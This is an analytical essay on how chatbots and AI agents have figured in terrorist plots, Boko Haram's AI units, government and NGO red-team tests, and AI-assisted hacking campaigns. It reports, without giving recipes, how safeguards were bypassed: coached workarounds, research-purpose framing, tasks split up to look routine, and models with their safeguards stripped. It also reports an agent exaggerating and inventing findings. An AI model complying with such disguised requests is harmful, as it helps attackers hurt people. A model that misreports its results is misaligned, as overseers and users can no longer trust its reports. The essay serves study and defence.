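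Bartkus therefore had both a chatbot, which could offer advice, and a human partner. According to the government, Park contributed money, materials, his own notes and two weeks of practical work, and was still paying for chemicals a few days before the attack. Something Bartkus read in the chat may have made the bomb more powerful. But a record of a question doesn't show that the answer was right or that he used it, and more than three months of other preparation followed. If the chat application had refused him, he could have asked Park three days later, but the chatbot couldn't have replaced Park as a source of chemicals.

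### More plots, and what the count means

Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, covered chatbots in a report that the UK government published in July 2025. He knew of only one person who had discussed an attack plan with one. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after discussing the attempt with a chatbot. LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used* quotes Hall's conclusion: "The absence of Gen AI-enabled attacks could suggest the whole issue is overblown."

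Hall raised this as a possibility and a reason not to legislate too early. But according to Computer Weekly, he also thought a chatbot might make complicated instructions easier to follow, or give an attacker advice on avoiding surveillance that would otherwise have to come from a specialist contact. He expected the gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic" and to matter more for lone attackers than for organised groups. For chemical and biological weapons, he noted that an attacker would still need prior expertise and access to a laboratory.

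By the time Hall's report came out, the Las Vegas police had already published Livelsberger's questions, so at least one attack was known to have involved AI. Hall's observation that there had been no AI-enabled attacks may still be true if "AI-enabled" means that an attack could not have happened without AI, since neither American bombing clearly meets that definition.

The number of cases has grown. DW, the German broadcaster, lists attacks and foiled plots involving AI in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. According to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*, French police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man in May 2026 over an alleged plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris, and investigators said he had used AI in planning it. In late August, Montreal police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack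 and said he might have used AI to plan it.

*Tell Me How to Make a Bomb* (2026) begins with the Montreal arrest. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova wrote the analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. They count at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and they examine twelve violent plots in which the plotters had help from chatbots. They wanted to know whether AI plays a part in preparing attacks, so they left out its use in propaganda. They then compare the cases with experts' predictions about malicious use, which is a sensible way to check whether the predictions go beyond what has happened so far.

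A collection of this kind can show what plotters ask chatbots for, but not whether AI makes plots more frequent or more successful, because it includes only cases that involved AI. Researchers would need to compare them with a matching set of plots from the same years in which nobody used a chatbot. The number of cases can also rise simply because more people use chatbots. If half of all young men used them as casually as search engines, about half of the plots by young men would involve a chatbot even if the chatbots added nothing, and that share would rise every year as more people signed up. This probably explains some of the growth since 2025.

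"Involving AI" is also a broad category. DW's examples include the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California in 2025. He had used ChatGPT to generate pictures of burning cities and to ask about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. The pictures may be useful to a prosecutor, but people can start fires without a language model.

Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber, who track extremist use of technology, found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly during 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises their finding that plotters used the tools to learn and research faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive step-by-step guidance. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) relies on the same cases but adds that there is still limited evidence of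 AI improving the outcome of an attack. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a sceptical article in West Point's *CTC Sentinel*, examines propaganda, recruitment, reconnaissance and attack planning. It accepts that language models make some terrorist work quicker and more accessible, but it also finds little evidence that they significantly improve what terrorists can do.

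### Boko Haram's AI units

Two months after that article came out in May 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of Boko Haram that describes much heavier use of AI than any of the European and American cases. Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Its two main factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and a rival usually known as JAS. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, as HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports.

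By their account, foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State came to ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use AI. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers brought laptops, helped set up accounts and taught ways around the models' refusals. JAS members described similar training from other jihadist contacts. Both factions then created dedicated AI units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at between five and 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit and got answers back.

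The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. A former ISWAP commander quoted in Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* said that the group used AI to learn to handle guns and make bombs, for surveillance, and for tactics to turn a new idea into a workable attack. Others said that the group used it to identify and help repair captured military equipment, and to find out what had gone wrong in attacks. One man said that the group's explosions became bigger after it used AI for advice on the ingredients. Another described sending 200 fighters on a raid and losing 60, and said that the group had learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

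In the most concrete of these accounts, government forces dug trenches around army bases because ISWAP liked to attack them on motorcycles. The group then asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in the training and eight made the jump.

In one sense the chatbot helped, since ISWAP ended up with riders who could cross a trench. But the riders learned mainly through practice, and men died in the process. A chatbot's explanation didn't give them the tacit knowledge they needed, which Broekaert and Clarke distinguish from explicit knowledge in their account of the Islamic State's vehicle bombs. Motorcyclists facing a ditch might also have thought of jumping it without any advice, and the group might then have lost more men, lost fewer, or given up. Although the trench training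 involved plenty of trial and error, another former fighter credited AI with reducing it. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as telling Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

Juelich does discuss such deaths. She writes that casualties during experiments are normal in an insurgency and that her interviewees consistently thought AI had made them rarer, so she thinks readers should note the casualties without overstating them. Alex Thurston, a scholar of Boko Haram, quotes the passage in a critical essay, *Boko Haram Is Boring and Deadly*. Thurston objects that this discussion, along with reports of inaccurate answers, appears deep in a 93-page report whose abstract is much more alarming.

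### How far to trust the former fighters

Juelich probably did her interviews in 2025 and 2026, the dates given in her report's abstract, which Thurston reproduces. The abstract says that the activity the interviewees described took place mainly through 2024. Press accounts give earlier dates for the interviews. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* dates the last of them to mid-2025. Small Wars Journal dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, but it may have confused the date of the interviews with the date of the events.

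The fighters were mostly describing chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which were much less capable than those of late 2026. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, and Juelich didn't test whether the same methods would still work. So a group with the same training might now get fewer answers, better ones, or both.

Memory and motive are harder to correct for. The interviewees had left the group, and many were recalling events from a year or more earlier. Access to the tools was restricted, so rank-and-file fighters would often have known only what commanders told them the AI had advised. Commanders may also have found it useful to present unpopular orders as the AI's idea, though that is a guess. Some of the enthusiasm is plainly unreliable. One former jihadist told Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," but others described having to work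 around refusals. The same man said his comrades believed AI "knows everything", which would make them poor judges of how much it helped.

Premium Times found no platform records, forensic evidence or technical data in the report that tied the group to the AI systems. It is also unclear from the report whether Juelich contacted the companies. Their records would be the most useful check, at least for the models they host. Billing records from paid subscriptions might help the companies find the accounts. If they did, they could see what the units asked and the responses they received.

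However, Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade before this study, and she spoke to many of the 27 more than once, which gave her some chance to catch inconsistencies. Former members of two rival factions with different trainers also gave similar accounts of units, restricted access and training. So many people are unlikely to have invented the same dull administrative details. The evidence that Boko Haram used AI in an organised way therefore seems fairly solid, but there is much less evidence that AI made the group deadlier.

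Juelich acknowledges that her study documents only a perception of greater effectiveness. According to HSToday, she neither measures the improvement nor claims that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. In one passage quoted by ASIS International, she goes further, writing that several parallel improvements together "enabled complex operations", including coordinated drone attacks at multiple sites. The interviews could not show how much of those improvements came from AI rather than from better drones, more experienced crews or foreign instructors.

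Thurston would have liked Juelich to attempt at least a rough test, such as looking at fatality figures from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, or examining a few complex attacks from 2025. Thurston concedes that isolating the effect of AI would be remarkably difficult, even in ISWAP's wave of attacks that year. A more promising approach might be to find out which commanders attended the training and when, then compare their units' attacks before and after, with untrained units as a control. This would still be imperfect, because the foreign trainers probably taught other things too, and the group presumably sent its best commanders.

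Thurston also finds limited evidence of how the group used the internet before it had AI, so the baseline problem arises again. Boko Haram's baseline is high. The insurgency had been building bombs for well over a decade, and eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions the internet and the expertise of foreign and local fighters as existing sources of help. A group that already has bomb-makers can use a chatbot to refine a device, but it doesn't need one to start. Lone attackers have more to learn from AI, so Hall's expectation that they would gain more than organised groups could still be right, even though the best-documented user so far is a large organisation with the trainers, money and discipline to use AI well.

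Juelich bases her warning about worse weapons on the same interviews. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, and she argues that this openness, together with the group's enthusiasm for AI, should concern governments and developers. Thurston quotes her finding that some interviewees "did not categorically reject" chemical and biological weapons, but he thinks she was trying to elicit that answer. Declining to rule something out when a researcher asks about it is very different from planning it, and according to the abstract, documented use "remains conventional". CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared terrorist groups' plans for AI to "digital nuclear weapons", according to NDTV, but the former fighters mostly talked about guns, drones and motorcycles. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, concludes more modestly that AI is a "force multiplier" that makes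 existing tactics more efficient and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack.

### Skill and detection

In all these cases the usual question is whether AI improved the bomb. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, adds the question of whether AI makes the bomber harder to catch. It separates the two effects:

- Skill: future AI could give plotters better technical help than they could get elsewhere, so more of their devices would work.
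- Detection: future AI could give better advice on avoiding the police, or could reduce a plotter's need to contact other people, so fewer plots would come to light.

The report, which hasn't been formally peer reviewed, includes a preliminary review of historical terrorism cases that found precedents for both. AI systems that can interpret images, troubleshoot and tailor their guidance are starting to offer the kind of coaching that virtual planners give, without the exchanges that police might intercept. Undercover officers sometimes pose as experts or suppliers, and a plotter who asks a chatbot for advice has less reason to contact someone who might be an officer.

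GovAI's historical review shows that law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots. A small drop in detection therefore has a large effect. The figures here are invented to illustrate this. In each row, AI lets ten more plots in every hundred escape the police.

| Share of plots police foil at first | Share they foil afterwards | Plots that go ahead, out of 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
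| 20% | 10% | from 80 to 90 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 40% | from 50 to 60 | 20% |
| 80% | 70% | from 20 to 30 | 50% |

The more plots the police foil, the more attacks AI could add by helping plotters evade them. If police foil 80% of plots, AI that hid every plotter from them would multiply the number of attacks by five, twice the effect of making every attack work in the earlier invented example. Tests of AI models mostly measure technical knowledge, and GovAI concludes that they should also cover how a model might help someone evade the police.

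The share of plots that police foil is hard to know exactly, though. Plotters who lose interest without telling anyone aren't counted, and some foiled plots might never have led to an attack anyway. A counterterrorism sting can also inflate the share if the suspect would never have found a real supplier.

The known cases give the detection argument mixed support. Bartkus and Park met in online forums, posted chemicals across state lines and spent two weeks together, and none of this contact exposed them before the bombing. In some cases, then, human contact is only a modest risk for plotters. In Nigeria, AI led to more contact between people. ISWAP's commanders gathered in one place to meet foreign trainers, asked them for help when a model refused, and relied on associates abroad to help with accounts and subscriptions. An intelligence service could exploit every one of those links. As the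 tools become easier to use, groups may need fewer trainers, and their contacts could then fall as GovAI expects.

Using a chatbot also creates a record. DW reports that an expert told a UK parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings "increasingly document chat logs" in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or try to justify an attack. Prosecutors can read the suspect's own words in a saved conversation, often with timestamps, whereas a human mentor can lie or stay silent under questioning.

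But police get most of this evidence after the attack. The Las Vegas police read Livelsberger's questions after he was dead, and in Palm Springs the chat helped investigators reconstruct the bombing. For a chat log to help police prevent an attack, the developer would have to spot the conversation among a vast number of harmless ones and tell them in time. Many of the questions in these cases would have been difficult to spot. Nearly everyone who asks whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, for example, just wants to buy fireworks. Boko Haram's units also moved between accounts and companies, so each company had only part of the conversation.

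The balance between the help a chatbot gives and the evidence it leaves probably differs between attackers. A careless attacker who types his plan into a commercial chatbot under his own name gives the police evidence that reading a manual would not. A disciplined group that trains its users and rotates its accounts can get the advice with less exposure. If careless attackers are caught more often, court cases may make chatbots look more useful to the police, and less useful to attackers, than they are.

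## Do chatbots give usable attack plans when investigators ask?

Most tests of chatbots and terrorism measure compliance, meaning whether a model does what the user asks. In the better tests, an expert also checks whether the answer is right. Compliance differs from uplift, which is how much a model helps someone beyond what a web search would. A model can answer every request without providing any uplift, and one that refuses nearly everyone might still greatly help the few people who get past its refusals.

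### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, ran the best-known test of whether chatbots comply with such requests in spring 2026 and released the results that November. Its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the four, chosen at random, for help planning a mass-casualty bombing, and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO has not disclosed its prompts or which chatbots got which task.

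GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators triggered the safeguards on all four platforms but got around them with common techniques. Each platform then produced a plan in under 12 hours. Both bombing plans involved a vehicle bomb, while one of the plans to attack the grid used a drone and the other used firearms. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the bombing plans included advice on avoiding the police. GovAI wants tests to cover this kind of help.

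GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director who worked on the tests, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had read one set of instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. The investigators also found mistakes on their site visits. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one plan had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target.

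Walsh described the bombing plans as free of such errors. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions a proposed attack date that didn't match any scheduled event, and the exact dates seem to have come from the two bombing plans. A wrong date could greatly change how many people were near the bomb, though not whether it went off.

### How much time did the chatbots save?

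GAO states that "the information wasn't new" but that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

Speed can be real uplift, but GAO didn't measure it. No group of investigators tried to produce the same plans without AI, so "weeks or months", the most quotable claim in GAO's summary, is an estimate. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports an objection from Anthropic, which makes Claude, that the test could not measure uplift without such a baseline. According to IBTimes UK, GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. That is a reasonable limit for an audit.

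Even if GAO's estimate is right, the effect on harm depends on how much of the work in a plot is planning. Suppose a bombing takes 400 hours, 100 of them spent on research and planning, and a chatbot cuts those 100 hours to 12, so the whole plot takes 312. Under Klempner's rule that half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles, about 28% more people would try, and the invented total of 30 casualties a year used earlier would rise to about 38. If planning had taken 300 of the 400 hours and the chatbot had also cut it to 12, the total would rise to about 107. The Palm Springs bombing, which involved shipments of chemicals and weeks of work in a garage, looks more like the first case. Walsh told Cybernews that the AI can't go to the store for you, though he expects agents to take over more of the work.

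It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. Professional investigators know what a finished plan should contain and can tell when an answer is evasive, whereas a novice might accept a bad answer or stop at the first refusal. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans came from. GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had eventually provided information someone could use in an attack.

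GAO tested each platform only once. It agreed with Anthropic that this was too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the four platforms. It left some instructions untested and modified some of its checks for safety, so "viable" rests partly on expert opinion. GAO also wrote that if its staff had been malicious and had carried out the plans, "we could have caused grave harm". The tests don't quite support that claim, since, according to MeriTalk, GAO also acknowledged that an attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied.

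### The companies' replies

The companies didn't deny that people can get past their safeguards. In its letter to GAO, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. It asked for enough detail to reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, argued that GAO had used paid American accounts, which it treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones. Most paying American customers may be lower risk, but a subscription is a small expense for someone planning a bombing.

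All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the models GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, several of which have since been replaced by newer ones. OpenAI, which did the most to check its improvements, replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this, and replaying old requests is an easy test to pass, because an investigator facing a new model would change the requests until something worked.

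The companies and GAO also disagree about how to count harmful responses. Walsh told FedScoop that one company had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and the rest to something less harmful than the investigators wanted. OpenAI thought only three of the responses it reviewed fell short of its policies, which is about 1% of the 325. Walsh replied that the investigators still got what they were looking for.

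Both descriptions can be accurate. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each refusal. A chatbot with a low failure rate is therefore unlikely to give a harmful answer to someone who asks once, but much more likely to give one to someone who spends a day trying.

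Hundreds of prompts about bombs and substations, many of them refused, ought to be easier for a company to notice than one question about fireworks. But such monitoring did little in GAO's tests. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, by which time a real attacker would already have had the plan. Two others removed parts of chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors.

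### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

GAO's investigators were persistent and worked with four products. In July 2026, by contrast, Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, sent single questions to 27 models, without following up or trying to get around refusals. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that around a third of responses to almost 2,500 prompts gave usable help beyond what is easy to find by web search. DW gives the figures as 32% of more than 2,300 requests.

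Two of the 27 models had their safeguards deliberately removed, which raised the average. If each model received the same number of prompts, and every answer from the two altered models counted as usable, the other 25 still gave usable answers about 27% of the time, which is a lot for users who asked only once.

Adam Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) found that models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of responses, the model opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content, so a test that looked only at the first sentence would have counted these as refusals. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in areas that included operational security, meaning how to avoid getting caught. Developers seem to have trained models hardest on the question everyone expects, how to make a bomb, and less on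 requests for advice that could keep a plot hidden. If police foil most bomb plots, advice on hiding a plot may do more harm than advice on making a bomb.

Compliance also depended on the stated purpose of the request. It was 17% when the prompt declared a harmful aim and 42% when the same technical request came with a research purpose. Some of this gap is unavoidable if real researchers are to get any help, because a model can't check who is typing. But it means that these refusals are less effective against people who hide a harmful aim.

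Unlike GAO, Tech Against Terrorism tried to compare the chatbots' answers with what is available on the web. For each prompt, it had an AI agent run equivalent searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference. By Hadley's account, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine gave accurate content that someone could act on.

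This is better evidence of uplift than anything in GAO's tests, but it shows only that some answers contained more than the search results did, not that a reader would get further with them. One such answer was enough to put a model among the 15, and each model gave about 90 answers on average. The result also depends on how well the AI agent searched. The comparison may understate what a chatbot adds for a frightened 19-year-old, who may search less well than the agent, and overstate it for a patient extremist who already knows which forums to read.

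Hadley thinks sceptics are wrong to look for a single answer that makes an incapable person capable. He argues that, for someone radicalising alone, small corrections and steady encouragement add up over a long exchange. He may be right, but his benchmark can't show it, because every test was a single question and answer.

A second edition in October 2026 had 627 requests and ranked 134 models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and only two provisionally passed. Both were Anthropic's, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. These numbers look far worse than July's because they count models, and one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject is enough for a model to fail. Just under 2% of responses to users who said they were terrorists were usable, compared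 with 16.9% of responses to users who said they were safety researchers. In CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the organisation cautions that the benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it".

### Models with their safeguards removed

Most models with intact safeguards refused more often than not. The July test included two versions of open-weight models that third parties had altered and anyone could download. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. In October, all 13 altered models failed. One was based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The original scored 97 out of 100 for safety and the altered copy about 3, according to CBS News.

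Altered copies of popular open-weight models appear online less than three days after release. An attacker who uses one doesn't have to keep trying for 12 hours, as GAO did. On the evidence of these tests, the safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude matter mainly to the extent that those models are better than the ones an attacker can run unsupervised.

A compliance rate measures how often a model agrees to help, but not how good its help is. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may agree to everything and still give poor advice, and Hadley notes that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. An alarming list of 18 suggestions for an attack could consist of things any attacker would think of. More worryingly, the organisation found altered models that were only months behind the best ones.

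Hugging Face, which hosts many of these files, disputes that an altered model is necessarily harmful. When its staff investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the leading closed models mistook the work for an attack and refused to help, so the staff used Chinese open-weight models instead. That is a good reason not to count every refusal as a success, but it does little to justify copies that answer a self-declared terrorist, since few legitimate users need them.

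### From compliance to uplift

The safeguards tested in 2026 were good at stopping people who asked once and said what they wanted, but poor at stopping skilled people who had a day to work on it. Altered open-weight models had almost no safeguards. These findings are fairly reliable because GAO and Tech Against Terrorism used different methods and neither sells chatbots, although Tech Against Terrorism wants governments and developers to fund benchmarks like its own.

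Their staff disagree about what this means for AGI. Walsh compared present technology to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and called it "a step before that", according to FedScoop. Hadley considers existential scenarios very unlikely and thinks they draw money away from harms that are already killing people. Neither man's tests can settle this, because a chatbot that provides a bomb plan when pressed is doing what a user wants. That shows its developer has weak control over it, but not that it has aims of its own.

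Neither organisation found out whether a beginner with a chatbot would get further than a beginner with a search engine, which would take a trial with a control group. GAO may eventually come closer to an answer. Representative August Pfluger asked it to examine how AI has changed what violent extremists can do, and MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* reports that GAO accepted the request but was waiting for staff to become available.

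## What has AI added to malware and hacking?

Someone writing malware can run it on a spare computer, see what went wrong and try again a minute later, whereas a bomb-maker who follows bad advice may not find out until the device fails or kills him. The malware writer also needs no chemicals, so no supplier can report him. Most of the work is writing code, which language models do well, and an AI agent can do the testing for him.

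One Russian-speaking espionage group has automated this kind of repetition. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and kept changing it until none recognised it. Attackers used to have to rework their malware themselves each time antivirus companies learned to spot it. Anthropic thinks AI has shifted the burden onto defenders, "at least in theory".

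Trial and error is riskier against a real target because failed logins and scans leave traces that the victim's security staff may notice. Attackers also still need servers, stolen passwords and a way to turn stolen data into money. But one hacker can attack dozens of organisations in the time a bomber needs to prepare to attack one building, and AI can raise that number.

### Criminals who depended on AI

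In January 2025, someone in the UK began advertising ransomware on criminal forums. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding malware from antivirus software $1,200. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the seller had Claude write the difficult parts and seemed unable to build the encryption or fix problems without it.

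This is probably the clearest known case of AI letting an unskilled person make malware. It is weaker evidence of harm, because Anthropic gives no sales figures and names no victims. Criminals could also rent ransomware from competent developers long before chatbots existed, so the seller's customers gained another supplier, and perhaps a lower price, but not a new kind of malware.

Another criminal in the same report did more damage. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during the break-ins, sorted the stolen files and worked out how much each victim could pay. Most of the ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. However,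 he had given the agent a long file of instructions on his preferred attack methods, so he may already have known a fair amount about hacking.

An article from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, gives FunkSec as another example of what it calls democratised cybercrime. FunkSec, a group with apparently limited skills, briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware actor in 2024. The security company Check Point found that AI had generated much of the group's code. The article also describes a nearly autonomous attack on 17 companies in September 2025, but this description seems to combine the extortion case with a separate espionage campaign.

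For comparison, North Korean hackers who opened four Claude accounts in October 2024 never got to use the model. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts before the hackers had typed anything, and the hackers abandoned the other two. Losing Claude clearly didn't stop their campaign, which infects software developers through fake job interviews. It went on to produce new malware and compromise more than 140 victims, though the hackers may have switched to another company's model.

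### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the operation worked:

1. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.
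2. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked routine on their own.
3. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws and wrote exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw.
4. A person reviewed the findings and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.
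5. Claude then collected passwords, tested where they worked, copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. A person approved what the group would finally take.

The second step is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor described with their phishing example. The volume of activity eventually exposed the group, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

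Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If operators' time were the only limit on a hacking group, the same people could run five times as many attacks if AI did 80% of the work, and ten times as many if it did 90%.

These multiples are upper limits, because other things slow a group down. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. The group got into only "a handful" of its 30 or so targets, and nobody knows how many it would have got into without AI.

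The percentage is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests. By that kind of measure, the ordinary network scanners that hackers have used for decades also do nearly all the work of scanning a network. The group relied overwhelmingly on such standard, freely available tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. Anthropic treats this as a warning that others could easily copy the method, but it also means the campaign needed no new hacking technique.

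Security specialists criticised the report soon after it came out. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* asked whether the central claim was true. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some experts thought Anthropic had understated the human role, and some suspected the report was marketing. In The Stack, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

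Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, which is a more serious problem than its motives. Security companies normally publish the internet addresses, file names and other traces an intruder leaves, so that defenders can search their own records for them. Anthropic's report includes none of these. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists the campaign in its public catalogue of hacking campaigns, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's description and adds no independent confirmation.

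Anthropic's claim that the campaign happened seems credible, since it is hard to see why the company would invent a story in which its own product broke into government agencies and then gave its users false information. The exact share of the work it attributes to AI seems much less credible. Anthropic provided better evidence in September 2026, when it published traces for several groups. Two months earlier, Microsoft had also described one of the Russian-speaking group's methods, which involved hijacking hotel Wi-Fi.

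### Malware that consults a model while it runs

Most AI-written malware is ordinary software by the time it reaches a victim. A few programs go further and send requests to a language model from the infected computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), by the Google team that follows hacking groups, lists five pieces of malware with new AI features. Three had appeared in real operations, but one of those contains text meant to confuse AI-powered security tools and doesn't consult a model itself. That leaves two:

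- PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, asks an open-weight model for the commands to gather documents and system information, then runs them.
- QUIETVAULT steals programmers' login tokens and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets.

PROMPTSTEAL requests a few short commands from a model that a competent programmer could have written in advance. The benefit is probably that the commands are not stored in the program, where an antivirus scanner could find them. But the malware then depends on the model returning correct commands and on an internet connection that the victim may be monitoring.

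Another of the five, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code every hour to avoid detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTFLUX was unfinished and couldn't compromise a network. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Assured (2025) that most of this malware was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical".

The fifth program, PromptLock, is the best example of overstatement. Early reports in August 2025 presented it as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it was a prototype that researchers at New York University built to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack. The university's own article, listed in the reading list of Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*, was titled *Large language models can execute complete ransomware attacks autonomously*. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms,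 the prototype is evidence of plausibility, and the early reports wrongly presented it as observed use.

Google's table correctly labels PromptLock, a university experiment, as a proof of concept. But the table also includes malware that Russian intelligence used in a war, so anyone who measures the threat by counting rows will count the experiment as an attack.

### From productivity gains to larger operations

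As late as February 2026, the evidence suggested that hackers were using AI as a productivity tool. State-backed hackers were using Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code, but that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, found none with "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It also found that Xanthorox, a service that criminals advertised as an independent AI model, ran on jailbroken commercial models.

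In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. It also reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had built with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), this one got around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Their own mistakes probably disrupted the plan, and Google reported the flaw to the maker, who fixed it.

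Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the main ones are:

| Who | Reported results | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics | Helped write an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw; searched networks; built a site for looking up victims' personal data |
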